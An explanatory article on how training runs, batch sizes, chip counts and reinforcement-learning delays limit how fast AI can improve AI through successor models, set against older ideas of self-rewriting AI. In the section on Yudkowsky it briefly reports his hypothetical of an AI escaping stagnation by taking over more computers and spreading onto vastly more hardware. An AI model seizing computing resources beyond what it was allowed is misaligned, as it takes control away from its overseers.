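# Training time and compute as limits on AI improvement through successor models

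## How a successor model is made, and how that differs from self-editing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research on improving AI. Their work can go into a successor, which is a new model that must be trained before anyone can use it, or into a self-edit, which is a change to the system already running, for example to its instructions. Training a successor takes weeks to months and uses a large share of a developer's computers, while a self-edit can take effect within seconds. How fast AI could improve AI therefore depends heavily on how much of the improvement requires training a successor.

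### Weights, training and compute

Most of today's leading AI systems are built on large language models. These are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and much the same program could run a very capable model or a useless one. The difference is in the weights, which nobody writes by hand.

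Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. A training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in its outputs, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced that error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order, however many computers the developer owns.

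Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained weights. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on fast, checkable feedback of this sort.

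Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method halves the operations needed, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

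### One generation from start to finish

A developer whose current model already helps with research starts the cycle by looking for improvements, such as a change to the network's design, a better training algorithm, cleaner data or new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. AI systems now write much of the code for this work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, indicating that AI systems wrote only a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than four fifths by May 2026.

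Many ideas for improving a model don't help, so researchers test them by training small models with and without a change and comparing the results. These trial runs use experimental compute, which is compute used on models that nobody will deploy. The changes that improve the results go into a training recipe for the next large model.

The final training run then produces the weights that will actually be used. Developers can adjust some things during the run, but a new network design found in the third week generally has to wait for the next model. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that current training runs can take three months or more.

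The developer then evaluates what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely. Some of this testing can start on unfinished versions, but the developer can't judge the final model until its weights are finished.

Finally, the developer sets the new model to work on research, with little delay. Copying weights is quick, and the new model can replace every copy of the old one. The number of copies may be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. If expert-level models cost no more to run than today's, the copies would do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues also write that improved systems can go back into research "almost immediately", but they are contrasting software with chip factories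 and counting only the time after the improved system exists. They list the training run needed to produce that system as something that could slow progress.

In practice, developers overlap these stages and look for the next improvements while a run is in progress. Several releases may also share one pretrained model, so a new version number need not mean a new generation. Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) simplifies the cycle to two steps in sequence, "improve AI software" and "retrain AI". At the time, a training run took about three months and new frontier models came one to two years apart, so training took up between an eighth and a quarter of the cycle.

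### The older picture: a program that rewrites itself

The idea of AI improving AI is much older than this way of building AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

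Good's argument is about successors, with one machine designing another. In this passage he doesn't say how long it takes to design or build each machine, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. The logic would be the same whether each step took a week or ten years. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good also leaves the repetition implicit, so the reader has to infer that a first AI creates a second and the second creates a third.

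The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different mechanism, which starts with a "seed AI", his term for a program that people build to understand and improve itself. In December 2008, in essays from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he defined recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. The essays are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He deliberately kept the term narrow. People invented farming and science without redesigning their brains, so human history contains no example of recursive self-improvement in his sense.

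He explained the effect using a bond. If an investor spends the $10 of interest earned each year, the total return grows linearly. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the return grows exponentially, because the output has become an input. In symbols, *y* = *f*(*t*) becomes d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), so the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. The equation includes no delay, so any gain by the system immediately raises its rate of progress.

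Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could stall as well as speed up. He argued that a process that feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. His example of a flatline was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it becomes perhaps 50% faster once and then never improves again. He also denied that mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff, because real life would include so many jumps and bottlenecks.

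The times he did mention depended on thinking and hardware. He counted an AI as flatlined if it needed fifty years to make the changes it had in mind, though it might escape that state by taking over more computers. He also imagined a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. None of these examples involves training a replacement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both saw that the length of the loop matters, though neither gave a measurement. Hanson wrote that tools which help to improve one another advance especially quickly when the cycles of aid are short and the aid is strong. Yudkowsky proposed that how far one competitor can pull ahead depends partly on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

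The idea of an AI rewriting itself fits today's models poorly, because their abilities lie in weights rather than readable code. An AI system that discovers a better pretraining algorithm doesn't immediately become more capable, because the algorithm helps only once a model has been trained with it. Other discoveries help immediately. Forethought's note on retraining lists better prompts, better tool use, cheaper running of the model and perhaps fine-tuning as gains that need no retraining. Prompts and tools are part of the scaffold, the code and instructions around a model that turn it into a working agent.

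Ord considers how far such edits could go on their own if an agent repeatedly redesigned its scaffold while the model inside stayed fixed. He expects some improvement but thinks it very unlikely that the process would take off. This case is close to Yudkowsky's compiler example. Ord's conclusion is a judgement, and he reports no experiment to support it.

### Generation time

Ord calls this waiting time the generation time. It is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes, from a given AI system to the improved system that takes over its research work. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to those that it causes. Audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker shows why the length matters. When they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about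 a tenth of a second, which are too short for most people to notice, so a smooth curve describes it well enough. A smooth curve describes AI improvement less well if each step takes several months.

Ord lists six loops through which AI could improve AI: new ways of manufacturing chips, better chip designs for existing factories, faster pretraining, pretraining that yields a more capable model, fine-tuning of a system's own weights, and changes to its scaffold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives more detail on how long some of these loops take.

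| What the AI system improves | Time before the gain can feed back into research |
|---|---|
| Its scaffold | Seconds (Ord) |
| Its own weights, through fine-tuning | Much less than a full training run (Forethought) |
| The pretraining of the next model | Months (Ord); about three for a leading model in 2025 (Forethought) |
| Chip designs and technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips (Forethought) |
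| The number of chip factories | Years (Forethought) |
| The basic method of chipmaking, such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography | Decades (Ord) |

These figures are rough, and some omit part of the work. An agent may rewrite its prompt in seconds, but testing whether the new prompt is better can take hours. Similarly, the generation time for a successor model includes research, testing and evaluation as well as the final training run, minus any time the developer saves by overlapping these stages.

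There is also a trade-off between Ord's two pretraining loops. A developer can use a gain in efficiency to train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time.

### The objection from training

If every important gain requires a long and costly training run, progress cannot compound faster than developers can complete runs. This is an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The objection concerns both elapsed time and compute.

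The length of a training run limits how many times a year one gain can help produce the next. Suppose a generation takes twelve months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up training, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if research took no time, each generation would still take three months, allowing four a year. Those four steps could still be large. A doubling each time gives a 16-fold gain in a year, and a tenfold improvement each time gives a 10,000-fold gain.

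Overlapping runs would not get around this either. A developer could start one run and finish another every month, but a run that begins in February cannot use what a model finished in April discovers. The runs would also have to share chips.

Compute would limit improvement through successor models even if training took almost no time, because training and research share the same chips. Chips being used for a final training run are not available to test ideas or run copies of the AI researchers. More chips can shorten a run, to the extent that the work can be divided among them, but using twice as many chips for half the time takes the same total compute. A more efficient algorithm can reduce both the compute and the time needed.

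Forethought's note on retraining gives the fullest statement of the objection while trying to answer it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the need to train each new generation would delay the acceleration of software progress but not prevent it. It also credits Ege Erdil with a stricter version of its model, in which every new AI model must be trained from scratch. Ord puts more weight on elapsed time. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero, and he shows that a fixed minimum would rule out the most explosive kind of growth but still allow growth faster than exponential.

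The compute argument against an intelligence explosion comes mainly from a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which concerns experiments more than the final training run. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, treat compute and long training runs as separate frictions. They call the evidence on compute mixed and write that direct evidence is lacking on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back.

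## How long a training run lasts and why

Chan and colleagues' figure of three months or more describes current practice, and a developer could choose a different length. The time a run takes follows from how much compute the developer puts into it and how fast the chips work:

run time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is usually far below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips.

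### A worked example

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check the formula. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, but it uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, and only those count towards the compute. Its developer, Reflection, pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, at an average utilisation of 18%. The formula gives a run time of 15.5 days.

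The run actually took 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. Most of the difference from the estimate was lost time, since only 77% of those days went into training steps that counted towards the final model. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 20 days. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, or about once every five hours. It typically resumed within ten minutes but needed most of another hour to get back to full speed. For 1.7 days, Reflection used the cluster for something else.

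Better engineering can shorten a run without extra chips. Reflection made a batch of fixes and relaunched the job for the last fifth of the training steps, and the share of time spent on productive training rose from 73% to 92%. The whole run would have taken about 13 days with no interruptions and at its best steady utilisation of 21%.

Beam's longest stage was reinforcement learning, which Reflection ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. This stage used about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. The formula is less useful here because the run could go no faster than the model finished its attempts at tasks. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were generating those attempts. The three stages add up to about 54 days, including about four days of intermediate training between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

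A training run can take a long time even if it uses relatively little compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with 32 billion weights, describes a main pretraining phase of 5.5 trillion tokens. This phase used about a third as much compute as Beam's pretraining but took twice as long (about 45 days), because the developers had at most 1,024 chips of an older type. The work up to the evaluation of the first finished model took 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an even smaller project, which used about 250,000 chip-hours in total. Its main phase lasted about 23 days on up to 512 chips, slightly longer than Beam's pretraining. Its developers used the formula in reverse, multiplying chip-hours by the speed achieved to calculate the compute used.

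### Observed run lengths

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a list of training times going back to 2010. The table shows some of its entries for language models, plus Olmo 3 and Beam. The compute figures for those two come from the six-operations rule and cover only pretraining.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
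| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 45 |
| Beam | 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 22 |

Training times for the notable models on the list, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. Epoch AI found faster growth for the largest language models, by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out.

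This growth may not have continued. Epoch AI's list includes six language models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, released between March 2023 and February 2025, and all six took between 89 and 104 days to train. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the increase came entirely from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. The list ends in July 2025, so it has no training times for the leading models of 2026.

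Longer runs have still contributed to the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 per year, the chips and their use account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Training compute would therefore grow about 3.6-fold each year if runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed.

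### The longest run worth starting

A developer that wants the best model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late lets the developer use better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), from Epoch AI, works out how best to balance the two.

They assume that the computing speed a dollar buys grows exponentially at a yearly rate *g*. For chips bought at time *S*, it is *H*₀e^(*gS*), where *H*₀ is the speed a dollar buys at the outset. A run that starts at *S* and ends at the deadline *T* then performs this much computation per dollar:

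*F* = *H*₀e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The total is greatest where its derivative with respect to *S* is zero, which happens when *g*(*T* − *S*) = 1. The best length for the run is therefore

*T* − *S* = 1/*g*

If a developer starts a training run a day later, the whole run is slightly faster, in proportion to *g*, but one day shorter. If the planned run is longer than 1/*g*, the extra speed is worth more than the lost day. A competitor who starts later can then do more computation by the same date for the same money.

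Sevilla and colleagues calculated *g* from several trends. They estimated that chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives *g* = 0.281. For algorithms, they used an older finding from image recognition, a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, which adds 0.541. Budgets for the largest runs were growing faster than either, which adds 1.03.

| What improves while the developer waits | *g* per year | Best length |
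|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The 6.5-month figure is a correction from 2023, and the article still gives the earlier result of about 2.5 months in places.

Growing budgets favour short runs only if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. If it can add new chips during the run, it doesn't need to wait for next year's money, and the best length with improving chips and growing budgets goes back to 3.55 years. Better algorithms are harder to add partway through, because the developer more or less fixes the training recipe at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which chips and algorithms improve, budgets grow, and the developer can add chips during the run. The best length is then 10.2 months. This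 is shorter than the 1.22 years for improving chips and algorithms alone because a better recipe would also benefit the chips added later, so there is more to gain by waiting for one.

In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates. It left out budgets, reasoning that developers can now add chips to a run in progress. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35 times a year, the best length was 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch then projected from the trend in actual training times that runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have little reason to make runs longer.

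The 2027 date depends on training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Grok 3's run was already shorter than that trend predicted. At that rate, run length would grow from 90 days in February 2025 to 8.6 months in the spring of 2028. If the largest runs stay near three months, as they did from 2023 to early 2025, they won't reach the 8.6-month limit.

The limit on run length has changed little. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, faster than in either earlier calculation. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, this shortens the optimal run length to about 8.0 months.

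### Criticism of the argument

Real developers may not plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by a student who worked with Epoch researchers in 2023, compares the theory with data on past runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs in the initial dataset had the necessary information.

The student considered two of the theory's assumptions both false and important. The first is that chips improve smoothly. New chips come out every one or two years, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same ones. The second is that chips are worth nothing after the run. Developers can use them for other work or rent them out, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the theory implies. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, the best strategy under the theory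 would be to wait until the last moment and then train on an enormous cluster, but limits on dividing up the work make this impossible.

The data also showed little sign that developers were making the theoretical trade-off. On average, their chips were 2.54 years old and provided about half as much computing speed per dollar as the best available. Longer runs didn't use less efficient chips than shorter runs from the same year, except in 2016, when the data included only four runs. People from the open research group EleutherAI told the student that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable to plan around.

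The student also found that longer runs got much more computation per dollar, and took this as evidence that developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weak evidence because the calculation counted the full price of the chips for every run, however briefly the run used them, so longer runs were almost certain to look cheaper per unit of computation.

The theory worked better as an upper limit. The longest run in the student's data lasted six months, exceeding only the strictest version of the limit, which was then 5.4 months. The student was more than 95% confident that the theory misdescribed how developers had chosen run lengths, but still found most of its limits plausible. A separate, admittedly crude estimate from the data alone suggested that runs would stay below about six months until 2030. Some systems other than language models have trained for longer, and Epoch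 AI's list now includes two that play games, OpenAI Five (296 days) and DreamerV3 (272 days).

In a comment on the LessWrong post, Sevilla accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. The original article had already argued that developers needn't calculate the best length themselves. If many of them start runs at different times, the model trained with the most compute in any given quarter will tend to be the one whose run was closest to that length.

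The objection about chips also matters less than it did in 2022, because algorithms now account for most of *g*. Algorithms that improve threefold a year contribute 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for chips. If waiting brought no better chips, the best length for a run would rise only to 10.9 months. Chips still have value after a run, but that is a reason to train for less time on more chips, so it doesn't undermine the theory as an upper limit.

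Other pressures also favor shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues note that uncertainty about future progress makes long commitments risky, and that faults can force developers to discard part of a run. While training OPT, a language model released in 2022, Meta couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time. Beam's quick recoveries suggest that this problem has eased.

If a developer could add better algorithms to a run already under way, it would have less reason to delay the start, and the run could exceed the limit. Training in stages already allows some of this. Reflection could revise its reinforcement learning methods while Beam was still in pretraining, so the limit arguably applies to each stage rather than to the whole run.

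### Faster research and shorter runs

If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, *g* rises and the best training run becomes shorter. The figures below are calculated from Epoch's formula but are not Epoch's forecasts. They are based on constant hardware progress of *g* = 0.28 and a current rate of software progress equal to a threefold gain in algorithms each year.

| Software progress compared with today | Best length |
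|---|---|
| Same speed | 8.7 months |
| 2 times faster | 4.8 months |
| 5 times faster | 63 days |
| 10 times faster | 32 days |

In the last row, algorithms improve as much in one year as they would in ten at today's rate, becoming about 59,000 times more efficient. Much smaller accelerations would barely change current practice, because leading runs are already much shorter than 8.7 months. The best length would fall to 90 days only if software progress were about three and a half times faster than today.

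Faster research gives developers a reason to shorten their training runs, so the training delay is not fixed. In his model of retraining, published by Forethought, Tom Davidson assumes that developers will shorten them.

However, the formula shows only that a run longer than 32 days would do worse by the same date, not that a 32-day run can produce a frontier model. On the same chips, a 32-day run performs about 36% as many operations as a 90-day run, so it needs algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient to match the result. Algorithms take about eleven months to improve that much at today's rate, and about five weeks at ten times that rate. A developer might instead use more chips, if it has them and can divide the work among them. The formula doesn't guarantee that either will be enough, and it would give a run length of one hour if *g* were high enough.

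It also treats *g* as given, assuming that algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not anyone finishes a new model. In a feedback loop, faster progress may depend on the successor. Suppose today's AI systems can only double the speed of software progress, and a tenfold speed-up requires a better model. While the developer trains that model, research still moves at the doubled speed, for which the best training length is 4.8 months. The 32-day figure would apply only to the model after that one.

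## How far more chips can shorten a run

By the run-time formula, twice as many chips finish a run in half the time. This holds only while the developer can keep all of them busy, and some of the work has to happen in order. Training steps can't overlap, and within a step the data pass through the model's layers one after another. However many chips a developer has, a run therefore takes at least this long:

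minimum time = number of steps × minimum time per step

Extra chips can shorten a run in two ways, though both eventually stop saving time. They can process more examples at each step, so the run needs fewer steps, and they can split up the arithmetic within a step, so each step takes less time.

### Fewer, larger steps

At each step, the training program averages over a batch of examples to estimate how to change the weights. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why larger batches help up to a point. The estimate from a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful and the run needs about half as many steps. Two very large batches give almost identical estimates, so doubling a batch of that size doubles the arithmetic for very little gain.

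Suppose a model needs *S* steps and *E* examples to reach a given level of performance. *S*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps that could get it there, with enormous batches, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest examples, with small ones. McCandlish and colleagues derive this trade-off:

(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1)(*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

They define the critical batch size as *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. The equation also gives the cost of other choices:

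| Batch size (critical = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Examples (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If the time per step stays the same, a batch ten times as large needs ten times as many chips. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size shortens the run by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much compute. The next tenfold increase in chips shortens the run by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much compute. To get within 10% of the fewest possible steps, the developer has to process eleven times the minimum data.

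McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes unfounded assumptions, but its predictions were roughly right on eight tasks. The largest useful batch varied from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions in the video game Dota 2. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (*Power Lines*, 2025) found that the equation also fits language models well, except at very small batch sizes.

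### How the critical batch size grows

The number of steps in a large run depends on how the critical batch size changes with scale. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and counted the steps each needed to reach a target error. They used a stricter definition, under which the critical batch is the one that costs 20% more data than perfect scaling would, instead of twice the minimum. It grew when they trained on more data and barely changed when they trained a larger model on the same data. For a model with 302 million weights, the fitted relationship was

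critical batch size = 22.91 × *D*^0.47

where *D* is the number of training tokens and the batch size is also in tokens. Ten times as much data therefore allows a batch about three times as large, but the run still needs about 3.4 times as many steps. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size depends on data and not on model size.

A more recent analysis, Schaipp's *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), gives slightly faster growth. It treats a language model's error as the sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Because the term for steps is separate, even an infinitely large batch can't remove the error from taking too few steps. In the main fit, the best batch size grows as *D*^0.566, so ten times as much data needs about 2.7 times as many steps. Schaipp points out that the fit wrongly implies that a good enough model could predict text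 perfectly.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from various points in training. They trained each copy a little further with several batch sizes and recorded the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the error. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens.

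They then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run. It needed 43% fewer steps than a run with a small fixed batch and ended with a slightly lower error. A run that used the largest batch from the start needed 75% fewer steps and ended with an error only about 0.1% higher than the small-batch run's, which a developer in a hurry might well accept.

Better training methods may raise the limit further. The optimiser is the rule that turns each estimate into changes to the weights, and most of these measurements used AdamW or a similar one. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), a newer optimiser, Muon, had a critical batch size at least as large as AdamW's. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with batches of up to 2 million tokens in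 runs of 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data, although it uses a different criterion for the limit.

A run of 15 trillion tokens, about what the six-operations rule implies for Llama 3.1 405B, takes about 940,000 steps with batches of 16 million tokens. At one second per step, it lasts 11 days. Extrapolating Zhang and colleagues' formula to this much data gives a batch of about 36 million tokens and a run of about five days, but that is several hundred times more data than they used to fit the formula.

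### The time each step takes

One second per step is an illustrative figure, and a developer with enough chips could go faster. Llama 3.1 405B took 89 days to train. To do the same computation in 11 days, a developer would need about 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second.

As the number of chips grows, each one does less arithmetic per step and spends more of its time exchanging results with the others. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) analyse two ways this slows training. One is limited bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, ten times as many chips typically make training about five times as fast. The other is latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives or a tiny calculation finishes. Once latency is the bottleneck, adding chips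 doesn't make training any faster.

The latency limit is easy to calculate. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer performs two matrix multiplications as the data move forward and two more as the corrections move back. None of these can take less than about 9 microseconds, including communication. With 100 layers, a step takes at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

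At that speed, the 940,000 steps would take less than an hour. Reaching that speed would require close to 30 million chips even if they lost no efficiency, so latency has almost no effect on runs of today's size.

Bandwidth starts to limit training at a much smaller scale than latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that on Nvidia H100 chips, the efficiency of a three-month run starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that latency makes a run of that length impossible above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In their formulas, the largest run that fits within a given time grows with the square of that time, so the shortest efficient run for a given amount of compute grows with the square root of the compute. For Grok 3, which used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the shortest efficient run would be about 12 days. The actual run took 90 days, so by this estimate a developer with 7.5 times as many chips could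 have finished in 12 days without wasting much compute.

This margin shrinks as models grow. If training compute increases fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the shortest efficient run becomes about 2.2 times longer each year. Starting from 12 days in early 2025, it would reach three months in mid-2027.

That date is very uncertain and probably too early. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their compute limits could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, which means a factor of 3 to 10 in run length. They usually assume batches of 4 million tokens, and with batches of 16 million the shortest efficient run would be a quarter as long. In their main scenario, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies something closer to the fourth root, if developers increase data and model size together. Faster connections, some already on sale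 in 2024, could raise the bandwidth limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Hardware failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that chips never fail. In practice, failures become more frequent as clusters grow, and because the chips work in lockstep, one fault can stop the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports a similar rate for BLOOM, an earlier open language model. Its 384 chips had one or two failures a week, and at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 20 to 40 minutes.

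Beam needed most of an hour to get back to full speed after each interruption. A cluster that failed every half hour and recovered that slowly would never reach full speed. But developers have made large jobs more robust than this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. At that scale, failures add a few days to a three-month run.

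### Waiting for attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has to wait for the model's attempts at tasks, as Beam's did. The model produces each attempt one token at a time and may have to wait for programs it has started. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they can't make a long attempt finish much sooner.

In the simplest arrangement, synchronous training, every attempt must finish before the next update. If each round of attempts takes eight hours, 1,000 updates take 8,000 hours, or 333 days, even if the updates take no time. Most of the chips also sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that generating attempts typically takes more than 70% of the total time, and that adding chips does little to shorten the slowest ones.

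A developer could use larger batches to reduce the number of updates, since McCandlish and colleagues found that complex reinforcement-learning tasks tend to allow larger batches than other kinds of training. The more common remedy is asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the weights using finished attempts. The weights may have changed several times since an attempt began, so the model may be learning from an older version's behaviour. Developers usually limit the lag, which is how many versions old an attempt is, and *DORA* (2026) sets out this rule formally.

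Asynchronous training makes extra chips useful again. With a maximum lag of eight versions, attempts that began under version 1 can still help to update version 9. If the developer has enough chips to run nine overlapping sets of attempts, nine updates fit into eight hours, and the run takes 37 days instead of 333.

Old attempts are worse training data because they show the mistakes and successes of an earlier version of the model. As the lag grows, training becomes less efficient and can become unstable. Several recent methods try to correct for this. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), from Nvidia, uses only one attempt per task, whereas common methods compare several attempts at the same task and have to wait for the whole group. *GAC* (2026) tests another correction on reasoning problems and compares it with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The table shows their results alongside the time that 1,000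 updates would take with eight-hour attempts.

| Maximum lag | Time for 1,000 updates | Reported effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 333 days | None |
| 4 | 67 days | Stable for 6,000 updates with a 1.5-billion-weight model (*FlashREINFORCE*) |
| 8 | 37 days | Stable for 1,450 updates with a 30-billion-weight model (*FlashREINFORCE*) |
| 16 | 20 days | 53.7% average accuracy, against 53.8% for synchronous training; rival corrections were 4 to 5 points lower (*GAC*) |
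| 32 | 10 days | Ordinary GRPO collapsed, but the corrected method stayed stable (*GAC*) |

If these results carried over to eight-hour tasks, asynchronous training could remove most of the delay. But the results come from fairly small models, and attempts at the reasoning problems in *GAC* take far less than eight hours. The times in the table also hold only if asynchronous training needs no more updates than synchronous training.

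Long tasks cause a further difficulty when attempts differ in length. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model works on an attempt from the lag that builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but a long attempt is already old when it finishes. Harder problems tend to take longer, so a system that discards the oldest attempts may disproportionately discard attempts at hard problems. To keep them, the developer can either raise the maximum lag, which means the model learns from older data, or update the model less often, which makes training take longer.

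## The experiments, data and testing around the final run

Developers use most of the compute for developing a new model outside the final training run, mainly for experiments. They also need time to prepare data and test the finished model. More chips speed up only some of this work.

### The final run's share of compute

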